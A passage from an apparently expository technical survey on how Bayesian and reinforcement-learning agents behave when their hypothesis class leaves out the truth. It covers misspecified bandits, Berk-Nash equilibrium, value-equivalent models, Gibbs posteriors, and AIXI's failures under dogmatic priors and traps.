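Suppose an agent acts for T steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its hypothesis is right about the rewards in each state but slightly wrong about which state comes next. For every state and action, the probability the hypothesis assigns to any event at the next step is off by at most ε.

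Now run the world and the hypothesis side by side from the same starting state, with the same policy. As long as the two runs agree, the policy takes the same action in both. We can then pair their random outcomes so that they differ at the next step with probability at most ε. By step t, the runs have therefore separated with probability at most (t − 1)ε, and once they have separated, the rewards differ by at most 1 per step. Adding this up over all T steps, the hypothesis misjudges the total reward of any policy by at most

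D = ε × T(T − 1) / 2

The agent follows the policy that looks best under its hypothesis. At worst, it overrates that policy by D and underrates the best policy by D, so it loses at most 2D, or ε × T(T − 1).

With ε = 0.001, the agent loses at most 0.09 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, and at most 9.9 out of 100 over a hundred steps. Over a thousand steps, the bound is 999 out of 1,000, which guarantees almost nothing. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps because an early error can make every later step worse.

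The same reasoning applies to the disaster bet, which has only one step. H1's probability for any event is off by at most 0.009, and the bet's best and worst results are 201 apart, so H1's estimate of the bet's value can be off by at most 0.009 × 201 ≈ 1.81. The actual error is that large, since H1's estimate is +0.80 and the true value is −1.01. H1's probabilities are close to the truth, but the stakes are high enough that this small error makes a losing bet look worth taking.

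Log loss can also provide a guarantee of this kind, but only when the KL divergence is very small. By Pinsker's inequality, the error in the probability of any event is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For this bound on its own to guarantee that the agent misjudges the bet by no more than 0.1, the divergence must be no more than about half a millionth of a nat. H1's divergence is almost thirty thousand times larger.

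Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on the regret of a Bayesian agent that learns from a fixed set of data before it acts. The bound depends on the average KL divergence between the models in the agent's posterior and the true environment. Under standard regularity conditions, the regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of data points N grows. If the agent's set of hypotheses is incomplete, however, the divergence may level off above zero, and then the bound does too.

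These guarantees need the hypothesis to be accurate for all the actions that the agent might consider, not only for those in the data.

### Badly wrong values and the right choice

A hypothesis can be far from the truth and still recommend the best action, as long as it ranks that action first. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, illustrate this with a choice between two options whose average rewards are 20 and 18. The learner wrongly assumes that the first option's reward is always three times the second's, so each of its hypotheses gives rewards of 3θ and θ for some number θ.

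If the learner fits θ by least squares to data from the first option alone, it gets θ ≈ 6.7 and values the second option at 6.7 instead of 18. From the second option alone, it gets θ = 18 and values the first at 54 instead of 20. Any mixture of data gives a θ between these two, so the learner always correctly ranks the first option higher. It does so even though the hypothesis with the smallest maximum error is off by 8.5 on each option, and the options' true values differ by only 2.

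Banerjee and Gopalan give a general condition for this kind of luck. If the hypotheses have d adjustable numbers, data from d suitable options determine those numbers exactly. The condition is that the truly best option comes out first in the exact fit to every suitable group of d options. It then also comes out first in a least-squares fit to any mixture of the data, because such a fit is a weighted average of the exact fits. Under this condition, two standard learning methods that keep exploring have a total regret that grows only as √T over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. Earlier worst-case results had shown that on some problems the regret grows linearly, with a loss per round proportional to the distance between the true rewards and the hypothesis class.

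These methods use least squares instead of Bayes' rule, but a Bayesian learner that assumes normally distributed noise and starts with a very broad prior would arrive at nearly the same estimates. The more serious limitation is that the condition depends on the true rewards, so the learner cannot check beforehand whether it holds. In the example, the learner's false assumption happened to favour the better option. If the rewards were 18 and 20, the learner would still prefer the first option, because every positive θ implies a higher reward for that option, and it would earn 2 less than it could in every round.

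### Being right only about what affects value

H2 is badly wrong about A and B, but it gives the correct value for the disaster bet. Researchers call a model value equivalent to the environment if planning with it gives the same values as the environment itself for the policies and rewards in question, even if the model is wrong about other things. Any forecast that gives the disaster a probability of 0.01 is value equivalent to the truth for this bet, however it divides the remaining probability between A and B.

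*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) applies a similar idea to planning over many steps. In a simple video game, a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit in the middle of a target earns 20 and any other hit earns 10. The agent's model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a surrounding patch that is too small to show everything relevant, so it sometimes predicts garbled explosions that never occur in the game. A reward function that is accurate for real screens need not give sensible rewards for these garbled ones. But the agent can still plan well if it assigns 20 points to the garbled screen that the model predicts after a hit in the middle.

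Talvitie proves a bound on the error in a model's estimate of the value of actions, which holds even if every screen the model predicts is wrong. The bound depends on how much the rewards differ at each step when the same actions are run in the model and in the game. These differences are added up, with less weight on later steps, and the sum is averaged. The theorem requires a game without randomness and simulated actions chosen without regard to the game's state. The bound is never weaker than the corresponding one that treats every wrong screen as a complete failure.

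A designer could therefore have the agent choose its hypotheses by how well they serve its goal. One way is to remove irrelevant detail from the data. If the agent records only whether a disaster happened, H2 becomes exactly right and the posterior slowly moves to H2. The log odds on H2 grow by only 0.014 nats a round on average, so the odds take about 330 rounds to reach a hundred to one.

Another way is to replace log loss with the loss that the agent cares about. Jewson describes such posteriors, known as Gibbs posteriors, in which the weight of a hypothesis is proportional to

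prior × e^(−w × total loss)

where w is a positive constant. Grünwald and van Ommen suggest a version that charges each hypothesis with the losses from the actions it recommends. With the disaster bet, H1 recommends betting, which loses 1.01 a round on average, and H2 recommends declining, which loses nothing. In the long run the weight therefore moves to H2.

The choice of w matters in the meantime. With w = 1, an agent with even prior odds will bet after a single quiet round at the start. With w = 0.001, it would need 235 quiet rounds in a row from the start, which has a probability of only about 9%, but it would also learn more slowly from disasters. Jewson notes that the formula doesn't determine the right scale, so the designer has to calibrate it. He adds that many such losses still lead to the true hypothesis when it is in the class, though less efficiently than log loss does. When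 the true hypothesis is missing, different losses generally lead to different hypotheses.

An agent that has chosen its hypothesis for one goal may therefore do badly when the goal changes. Suppose the agent has settled on H2, which is perfect for the first bet, while H1 is wrong about it. The agent is then offered a new bet that costs 0.1 to enter. It wins 1 after A, loses 1 after B and gets nothing in a disaster. The bet's true value is −0.1, which is exactly the value under H1. Under H2 the value is +0.49, so the agent accepts and loses 0.1 a round on average.

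The more goals a hypothesis has to serve, the closer it must come to the truth. A forecast over three outcomes has two free numbers, since the probabilities must add up to one. Valuing the disaster bet correctly fixes one of them and valuing the new bet correctly fixes the other, so only the true forecast values both correctly. With a thousand outcomes, a single bet fixes one of 999 free numbers, so many false hypotheses can serve a single goal perfectly.

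Ordinary Bayesian decision theory uses the same posterior for every utility function, so it does not have to choose a hypothesis again for each goal. Grünwald and van Ommen describe this as treating one's beliefs as correct in every respect. They propose treating beliefs as adequate for only some purposes and letting the goal determine how the agent learns. Such an agent should keep its full record of past observations so that it can score its hypotheses again when its goal changes. If it has recorded only whether each round ended in disaster, it has no evidence about how often A and B occur and must collect new data before it can value the new bet.

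## What happens when the agent's own actions decide what it observes?

In the disaster bet, the agent saw the outcome of every round whether or not it had bet. Many agents see only the outcomes of the actions they take. A shop that charges 10 for its goods learns how many it sells at 10, but not how many it would have sold at 2. Such an agent's beliefs determine its actions, its actions determine its data, and the data determine which of its hypotheses fits best, and so what it believes and does next.

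Economists have done most of the research on this loop between actions and observations. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) list deliberate simplification and biases such as overconfidence among the reasons people learn with an incomplete set of hypotheses.

### Two arms and a false assumption

Suppose that in each round an agent pulls one of two levers, called arms. A success pays 1 and a failure pays 0, and the agent sees only the result of the arm it pulled. It assumes that if arm A succeeds with probability θ, arm B succeeds with probability 1 − θ. This would be correct if the arms were bets on opposite sides of a coin toss. The agent's hypotheses are all the values of θ between 0 and 1, and it starts with a uniform prior over them. The example adapts one by Esponda and colleagues.

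Under this assumption, a failure on B is exactly as good a sign for A as a success on A. Say that A gets a point for each success on A and each failure on B, and that B gets a point for each success on B and each failure on A. After a points for A and b points for B, the likelihood of the data under θ is

θᵃ × (1 − θ)ᵇ

This is the likelihood for a coin that has landed heads a times and tails b times, so the agent estimates θ by Laplace's rule as (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). It therefore prefers whichever arm has more points. We assume it breaks ties by tossing a coin.

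If the true success rates are p_A and p_B, and the agent has pulled A in a share s of the rounds, the best-fitting hypothesis is

θ(s) = s × p_A + (1 − s) × (1 − p_B)

If the true rates add up to 1, the best-fitting hypothesis is p_A whatever the agent does. Otherwise it depends on s, and therefore on the agent's behaviour.

### Settling on the worse arm

Suppose that A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.9. While the agent plays A, each round gives A a point with probability 0.6 and B a point with probability 0.4, so A's lead grows by an average of 0.2 points a round. If A is k points ahead, the standard random-walk formula gives a probability of (0.4/0.6)ᵏ that B ever catches up. This is less than one, so the agent may never leave A. If A and B start level, the probability that the agent settles permanently on A is about 17%. If its prior favoured A by the equivalent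 of ten points, the probability would be at least 98%.

An agent that stays on A sees it succeed 60% of the time, and its posterior concentrates on θ = 0.6. It then predicts A's results as well as it would if it knew the true success rate. But it also believes that B succeeds only 40% of the time, and it never sees evidence against this because it no longer plays B. It therefore loses an average of 0.3 a round forever compared with playing B, even though the guarantee on log loss still holds for the data it collects.

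### Never settling on the better arm

Now suppose that A succeeds with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.2. The agent should always play A. But in each round that it plays A, B gains a point with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4, because the agent in effect treats A's failure rate as B's success rate. If it kept playing A, B would eventually take the lead and the agent would switch, so it cannot play A for ever.

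It cannot settle on B either. B fails 80% of the time, so while the agent plays B, A gains 0.6 points a round on B. Whichever arm is ahead loses ground, so the lead keeps returning to zero, and the lead divided by the number of rounds approaches zero. The average change in A's lead must therefore also approach zero:

s × (−0.2) + (1 − s) × 0.6 = 0

This gives s = 0.75. An agent that remembers every round plays A about 75% of the time and earns an average of 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.35 a round. Always playing A would earn 0.4. The agent comes to believe that both arms succeed half the time, so it continues to expect 0.5 a round even though it earns less.

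In both cases, the agent fails to do even as well as the best of the policies its hypotheses recommend. "Always play A" is optimal under every θ above one half, and "always play B" under every θ below it. With true rates of 0.4 and 0.2, the agent can never learn to always play A, however long it runs.

### Why patience doesn't help

An agent that cares about the future may accept a lower reward now in order to learn something useful. It values each arm at

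expected reward now + β × expected value of continuing with the updated beliefs

where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next round. This could make the agent try B, but only if it expected to learn more from B than from A.

The second term is always the same for both arms. A gets a point when A succeeds or B fails. Under any hypothesis θ, A succeeds with probability θ and B fails with probability 1 − (1 − θ), which is also θ, so A is equally likely to get a point with either pull. A point has the same effect on the agent's beliefs whichever arm it came from, so the agent expects the same future beliefs from both. The most patient agent therefore makes the same choices as one that cares only about the current round.

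Forcing the agent to explore occasionally doesn't fix this either. Suppose the true rates are 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, and the designer makes the agent pull B in one round out of ten. The agent sees B succeed in nine out of ten of those pulls. But the best-fitting hypothesis is θ = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the agent still rates A at 0.55 and B at 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, and it chooses A whenever it is free to. It would have to pull B in more than a fifth of all rounds to rate B above A.

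Thompson sampling is a popular way of exploring, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. After a thousand rounds on A, the posterior is so narrow around 0.6 that the chance of drawing a value below one half is less than one in a billion. In *Dynamic Decision-making Under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) classify what happens when Thompson sampling runs with an incomplete class and two arms whose rewards are normally distributed. The posterior may concentrate on the model they count as correct, concentrate on an incorrect one, or keep mixing between models for ever.

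A much simpler learner, which keeps a separate average for each arm, succeeds in both cases. In rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it alternates between the arms, and in all other rounds it plays the arm with the higher average. After n rounds it has made about √n trials, half on each arm. This number grows without limit, so both averages approach the true rates, and from some round onwards the learner always ranks the arms correctly. The share of rounds spent on trials goes to zero, so the learner's average loss per round does too.

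In a million rounds, this learner tries the worse arm 500 times. It loses 150 successes on those trials when the true rates are 0.6 and 0.9, and 100 when they are 0.4 and 0.2, plus what it loses early on while its averages are still unreliable. The Bayesian loses about 300,000 successes in the first case if it has settled on A, and about 50,000 in the second.

The learner wins because it doesn't use results from one arm to judge the other. A Bayesian agent could do the same by treating the two rates as unrelated, so the comparison doesn't count against Bayes' rule itself. That agent would arrive at nearly the same averages as the learner, although it might stop exploring too soon.

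### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, gave a general definition of the points at which the loop can come to rest. Let σ(x) be the share of rounds in which the agent takes action x. Let Q(·|x) be the true distribution of results after x, and let Q_θ(·|x) be the distribution that hypothesis θ predicts. The misfit of θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) × KL( Q(·|x) ‖ Q_θ(·|x) )

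This is the ordinary KL divergence averaged over actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. An action the agent never takes has no weight, so a hypothesis can be wildly wrong about it without increasing the average.

The shares σ are a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ over the hypotheses such that

1. every action with σ(x) > 0 has the highest expected utility under μ, and
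2. μ gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ).

With several players, each must meet both conditions, given what the others do. If the second condition instead required correct beliefs, this would be the definition of a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory.

The two-arm example has four such equilibria:

| True rates of A and B | Share of A | Belief about θ | Payoff | Best possible | Does behaviour end up there? |
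|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Sometimes |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Sometimes |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.9 | Never |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.4 | Always |

Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many actions and results, under mild conditions on the hypotheses. They also prove that if behaviour settles, it settles on an equilibrium. This second theorem assumes that players maximise only their current payoff and believe the environment is stationary, and that small random shocks affect their payoffs. It doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle, or determine which equilibrium it will reach. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2022), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that an equilibrium that meets a stricter condition is the long-run outcome with a probability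 as close to one as we like, for suitable initial beliefs such as the ten-point prior above.

One of the mild conditions is that a hypothesis which rules out a possible event must have nearby hypotheses that allow it. Esponda and Pouzo give an example where this condition fails. The true success rates of two actions are 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B, but the agent considers only the pairs (0, 3/4) and (1/4, 1/4). Given its payoffs, it prefers A under the first pair and B under the second. If it keeps playing A, it will eventually see a success, which the first pair rules out, so it will believe the second pair and play B from then on. But the first pair better fits the results of always playing B, and under that pair the agent prefers A. No equilibrium exists, and a single success on A can fix the agent's beliefs permanently.

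Massari and Newton, in *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, object to treating these equilibria as rational. They describe the agent as two players, one choosing actions to maximise payoff given the beliefs, the other choosing beliefs to maximise fit given the actions. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both players can end up worse off than they need to be. Suppose the true rates are 0.4 and 0.2, and the agent keeps believing that θ is 0.5 but always plays A. It would earn 0.4 instead of 0.35, and its misfit would fall from about 0.063 nats a round to 0.020. A Bayesian agent can't keep that belief, because the data from A would pull its estimate of θ down to 0.4.

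Massari and Newton report a reply to their objection, that the concept describes where learning leads and doesn't guarantee a good outcome. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants the agent to reach its goal.

### Cycles, and learning that makes things worse

The earliest of the main results concerns a firm that doesn't know how demand responds to its price. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in Mis-specified Models and the Possibility of Cycles*, showed that such a firm may keep changing its price forever. In Esponda and Pouzo's numerical version, the firm can charge 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher, so it should charge 2 and take in 68 a round. The firm believes that sales equal a − b × price plus normally distributed noise, but it considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5, which exclude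 the true values of a = 42 and b = 4.

If the firm always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This predicts sales at that price perfectly, but it predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so the firm raises its price. At 10 it sells only 2 units, and every line that fits this result makes the lower price look better, so the firm returns to 2. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 rounds out of 36.

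The firm's average revenue there is about 66.7, against a possible 68, so this false model costs it only 2%. The same calculation shows that the firm expects to earn exactly this average at either price. A firm that watched only its average revenue would therefore never suspect that its model was false, unlike the agent with the two arms, which expects 0.5 and gets 0.35.

*Active Learning with a Misspecified Prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) allows any finite number of actions but only two hypotheses. According to Esponda and colleagues, the model is set in continuous time, where a single randomly moving number describes the agent's belief, and the paper gives a complete account of when behaviour settles.

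*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies an agent that overestimates its own ability while learning about something else relevant to its choices, such as a teammate's ability. The proof that the agent's behaviour converges requires a single equilibrium and a condition on the shape of the noise.

A made-up example shows how learning can then make decisions worse. A manager and a teammate both have ability 10. The manager chooses how much work to delegate, and average output is the sum of their abilities minus half the gap between the work delegated and the teammate's ability. The manager is wrongly certain that its own ability is 14. At first it correctly estimates the teammate's ability at 10, so it delegates 10 and expects an average output of 24, but output averages 20.

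The manager never doubts itself, so it blames the teammate. To fit the latest results, it lowers its estimate of the teammate to about 7.3 and delegates less. Delegating too little reduces output to about 18.7, which seems to confirm that the teammate is weak. The estimate then falls to 5.6, then 4.4, and eventually approaches 2, while output falls to 16. A Bayesian that also keeps the older results moves more slowly towards the same point. At that point the manager predicts output perfectly, but output is lower than if it had never updated its estimate.

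If the manager instead put its own ability at 6, it would overrate the teammate, but its estimate would soon settle at about 12.7, with output at about 18.7. An equal degree of overconfidence lowers output by three times as much as this underconfidence does.

Each of these papers covers a special setting. Esponda and colleagues developed a more general method that tracks the share of rounds in which the agent has taken each action, instead of its latest action. They assume a single agent with finitely many actions, a fixed distribution of results for each action, and hypotheses described by finitely many numbers within a bounded range. They also assume that no hypothesis rules out something that can happen. The agent may be patient or short-sighted.

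They first prove that, after enough rounds, the posterior lies almost entirely on hypotheses that fit nearly as well as possible given the shares so far, even if behaviour never settles. The shares then approximately follow the rule

rate of change of σ = (what the agent does when it believes the best fit for σ) − σ

With true rates of 0.4 and 0.2, the agent plays A when s is below 0.75 and B when s is above 0.75, so s moves towards 0.75 from either side. With true rates of 0.6 and 0.9, the agent plays A when s is above 0.8 and B when s is below 0.8. This moves s away from 0.8, so behaviour never ends up at that equilibrium.

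When each hypothesis is described by a single number and each mix of actions has one best-fitting hypothesis, the agent's belief converges with probability one, provided that there are finitely many equilibrium beliefs. When hypotheses take more than one number to describe, the belief may not converge. Esponda and colleagues construct a case with three actions in which the agent wrongly thinks that its actions don't affect the results. Playing any one action makes it prefer another, and the share of past rounds spent on each action cycles forever. Each new round changes these shares less than the one before, so each cycle takes longer than the last.

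They also show that patience rarely helps. If all the best-fitting hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions the agent actually takes, any point where a patient agent's shares can settle is also a Berk-Nash equilibrium for a short-sighted one.

### False models that do no harm

Some false models still lead to good decisions. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a progressive income tax and chooses how hard to work. A worker who believes that tax is a fixed percentage of income learns the average tax rate and mistakes it for the rate on the next unit earned. The average rate is lower, so this worker works too much. Another worker believes that tax is a fixed sum plus a constant percentage of income, which is also false. But a straight line fitted to the tax on the incomes this worker actually earns has the correct average slope there, so the worker chooses the right effort.

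In Esponda and Pouzo's version of a story by Tversky and Kahneman, a teacher doesn't understand regression to the mean. A student's two performances are independent, so the teacher's comments on the first have no effect on the second. Poor performances tend to be followed by better ones, and good performances by worse ones. Because the teacher mostly criticises poor performances and praises good ones, the teacher wrongly concludes that criticism helps and praise harms.

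The teacher therefore begins to criticise fairly good performances too. The teacher now praises only the very best, which are followed by the steepest declines, so praise looks more harmful than before. The only thing in the model that limits this shift is a penalty for undeserved comments, proportional to how far the performance was from average. If the penalty is twice that distance, the teacher ends up criticising about 81% of performances instead of half.

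### When does the loop correct itself?

Updating can't reject every hypothesis in the class, so in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), the agent can also switch models, meaning sets of hypotheses. It uses one model to learn and act, but switches to a competing model if the observed data are more likely under that model by a factor above some threshold.

This works when the true rates are 0.4 and 0.2. A competitor with the true rates gains about 0.063 nats a round over the assumption that the rates add up to 1, so its likelihood is a hundred times higher after about 70 rounds. The agent then switches to it and plays A for good.

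With true rates of 0.6 and 0.9, the agent may keep its false model forever, even when the competing model is the truth. While it plays A, the hypothesis θ = 0.6 predicts every result as well as the truth does. If that hypothesis has a prior of w, the bound on log loss means that the true model can never assign the results more than 1/w times the probability that the agent's model assigns them. With a switching threshold of 10 and w above one tenth, the agent will never switch models while it stays on A.

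Ba proves that a model with finitely many hypotheses can survive against every possible competitor if and only if the agent has a positive chance of settling into an equilibrium where it correctly predicts the results of the actions it takes. The agent must also start with beliefs close to those of the equilibrium. With a more spread-out prior, some competitor is sure to displace the model.

In Ba's application to investment, extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and so never see evidence that they are wrong, while extreme optimists buy shares and gradually learn how the market really behaves. Ba also finds that the kind of overconfidence Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack studied is more likely to survive than underconfidence.

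If the agent can compare its model with an unlimited number of competitors, one may fit the data better by luck, and the agent may abandon even the true model. Adding more competitors is therefore not a complete answer, but Ba's results still hold for a limited number if the threshold is high enough for that number.

*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies an agent that fears its set of models leaves out the truth and hedges against this. The worse its models explain past observations, the stronger its fear. Depending on how quickly unexplained evidence raises that fear, the agent ends up maximising expected utility, preparing for the worst case, or doing something in between. Its behaviour may also cycle. Such an agent would have reason to worry if the true rates were 0.4 and 0.2. But if the rates were 0.6 and 0.9 and it had settled on A, it would have no unexplained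 evidence, so its fear would fade and it would keep losing 0.3 a round.

Selection by payoff can favor different models from selection by fit. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies a population in which each generation learns from the data of the one before, and models that lead to better actions become more common. If the population plays A when the true rates are 0.6 and 0.9, a mutant whose model assumes that the rates add up to 1.5 would fit the data equally well, conclude that B succeeds 90% of the time, and spread. But the paper shows that a population can also resist a mutant whose model fits better, if that model leads to a worse action. In the disaster bet, for example, a population that believes H2 declines the bet, while mutants that also consider H1 would come to believe H1, take the bet and lose.

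A single agent can't wait for mutants, but it can combine exploration with a test of its model. When A succeeds 60% of the time and B 90%, neither is enough alone. Forcing the agent to try B in one round out of ten still leaves it preferring A, and a test has nothing to detect while the agent plays only A. If the agent both explores and tests, it expects B to succeed about 45% of the time and sees it succeed 90% of the time. A competing model with the true rates then gains about 0.05 nats a round on the agent's model. After about 90 rounds, the competing model has given the observed results a hundred times as much probability as the agent's model has, and the agent has played B in only about nine of those rounds.

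## Does including every computable environment solve the problem?

In the failures described so far, the agent started with too few hypotheses. The delivery robot had no hypothesis about ships, and the agent with two arms had no hypothesis in which both arms succeed often. An obvious remedy is to include every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff proposed this remedy for prediction in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction with a hypothesis class that contains every computable probability distribution over sequences of observations, along with some that a program can only approximate from below. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is K bits long, the hypothesis gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. K depends on the programming language, but changing the language alters K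 by at most a constant (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

The bound on log loss means that the predictor loses at most K bits more than any hypothesis in the class. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the ships' timetable, and the robot hears every evening whether the bridge ran on time. Its forecasts for the bridge then have a total log loss of at most 100 bits. Each wrong forecast adds at least one bit, so the robot makes at most 100 of them, however long it works.

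AIXI is Marcus Hutter's extension of this predictor to an agent that acts. At each step t, the agent takes an action and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for percepts once the actions are known, and ξ is the average of all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. An AIXI with a lifetime of m steps takes the action that achieves the first maximum in

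max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(eₜ … eₘ | history and actions)

Each max ranges over the possible actions at one step, and each Σ over the percepts that might follow. The agent therefore plans its best response to everything it might observe. A version without a fixed lifetime gives later rewards less weight so that their sum stays finite.

If the true environment is in the class, AIXI's estimate of the reward it will earn from its own policy converges to the correct value. Leike and Hutter stress that, as with other Bayesian agents, its estimates for actions it does not take may not converge.

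### When the Bayesian is sure to act well

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) gives a condition under which a Bayesian agent also learns to act well. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward approaches that of an agent that knows which environment it is in. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayesian agent's policy is too.

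The proof is short. Suppose some policy p loses at most Δ in total in every environment, compared with an agent that knows the truth. The Bayesian maximises its reward averaged over the environments, with their priors as weights, so its average loss is no larger than p's and is therefore at most Δ. No loss is negative, so the true environment's share of that average is also at most Δ. If w is the prior of the true environment, this means

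w × (the Bayesian's loss in the true environment) ≤ Δ

The Bayesian's loss is therefore at most Δ/w. Since w is fixed, the loss per step goes to zero whenever Δ grows more slowly than the agent's lifetime.

A small prior w multiplies the bound on lost reward by 1/w, whereas in prediction it only adds log(1/w) to the loss. For a hypothesis with a 100-bit program, the bound on lost reward grows by a factor of about 10³⁰, compared with 100 extra bits of log loss in prediction. The theorem may therefore guarantee nothing useful within any realistic lifetime.

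Hutter's main example is a class of environments where the next observation depends only on the last observation and action, and where some policy keeps returning to every state. In such an environment, an agent with a lifetime of m steps can act at random for about m^(2/3) of them, estimate the probabilities, and then follow the policy that looks best. For a lifetime of a million steps, that means exploring for about ten thousand. The agent's average loss shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/3) as m grows. A Bayesian agent that discounts future rewards must also look further ahead as it gets older. The most common form of discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor for each step of delay, does not meet this requirement.

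The class of all computable environments does not meet Hutter's condition. Suppose an agent must first choose between two doors. In one computable environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door leads to 0 forever. In another, the doors are reversed. No policy does well in both, so the class has no self-optimising policy and the theorem does not apply to AIXI.

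### A punishment the agent never tests

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can fail even at problems as easy as the robot's. They start with any mixture ξ over the computable environments and any computable policy, such as always taking the road. They then construct an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows this policy, but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. Their new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. The weights don't have to add up to one.

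While the robot stays on the road, the punishing environment and ξ give every observation the same probability, so no evidence can change the odds between them. The posterior of the punishing environment stays at

(1/2) / (1/2 + ε/2) = 1 / (1 + ε)

With ε = 0.1, this is about 0.91. The robot therefore expects a reward of at most 0.09 from the bridge, even if it would earn the maximum there without the punishment. Since it delivers half its parcels on time by road, it never tries the bridge. It would consider doing so only if its expected reward on the road fell to about 0.1. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

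The dogmatic prior still gives the true environment a positive probability, and it predicts almost as well as the original prior ξ. It assigns every sequence at least ε/2 times the probability ξ does, so with ε = 0.1 it adds at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits to the total log loss. But this small change in the prior can permanently determine how the agent behaves. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and a dogmatic prior makes it follow a policy that is right only one time in three. An agent that cared only about the next reward would avoid this, because later punishments would not deter it.

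Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this prior is unnatural, but it is hard to say which priors are natural. They describe one attempt to define a natural programming language for this purpose, which failed because the probability distribution it required does not exist. They also trace the problem to discounting, a more general cause than bad priors. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it knows little, so it relies on its prior and may never explore enough to correct it.

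Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment gives the policy more reward than the rival when their actions differ.

### Thompson sampling and traps

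Thompson sampling can overcome a dogmatic prior. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study an agent that draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of the weight it gives to future reward, and then draws again. They prove that if the class of environments is countable and contains the true one, the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best it could still obtain goes to zero.

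With the dogmatic prior above, the robot would draw an environment other than the punishing one about one time in eleven. If the bridge was the best choice in that environment, the robot would try it, and the first parcel delivered on time would rule out the punishing environment. The proof depends on the true environment keeping some posterior probability. In the two-arm example, no hypothesis was true, and the same method could stay on the worse arm almost indefinitely.

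This extra exploration can sacrifice a lot of reward. Suppose there are 1,001 levers. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, a Bayesian that maximises expected reward pulls the first lever every time and earns 10 less than it would by always pulling the best one. A Thompson sampler that resamples its hypothesis after every round tries the unknown levers until it finds the best one, and loses about 500 on average.

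The loss can also be permanent if the environment contains traps, or mistakes the agent cannot undo. If the punishment for using the bridge were real, the Thompson sampler would still try the bridge eventually and then earn nothing. The theorem would still hold, because once the agent is in the trap, every action is equally bad and therefore optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case one contains a hidden treasure.

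To show that regret grows more slowly than time, they therefore assume that the environment allows recovery. An agent that behaves as badly as possible for a while and then switches to the best policy must be able to earn nearly as much reward from then on as if it had behaved well throughout. The difference must shrink to zero as the switch comes later. Hutter's theorem has no separate assumption about traps, but its condition excludes choices like the one between the two doors. AIXI's forecasts for its own policy converge without any such assumption, because an agent in a trap can learn to predict an endless run of zeros.

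Another approach is to add periods of deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent. Leike and Hutter discuss one such agent, BayesExp, whose average loss goes to zero in every computable environment. This guarantee has the same weakness, because BayesExp must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### AIXI is missing from its own class

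AIXI is not computable. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that it is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that always settles on the right one. Programs can do this for policies whose value is arbitrarily close to AIXI's. Because AIXI is not computable, an environment that contains a second AIXI is not computable in general either, so the class of all computable environments omits it and the first AIXI gives it a prior of zero.

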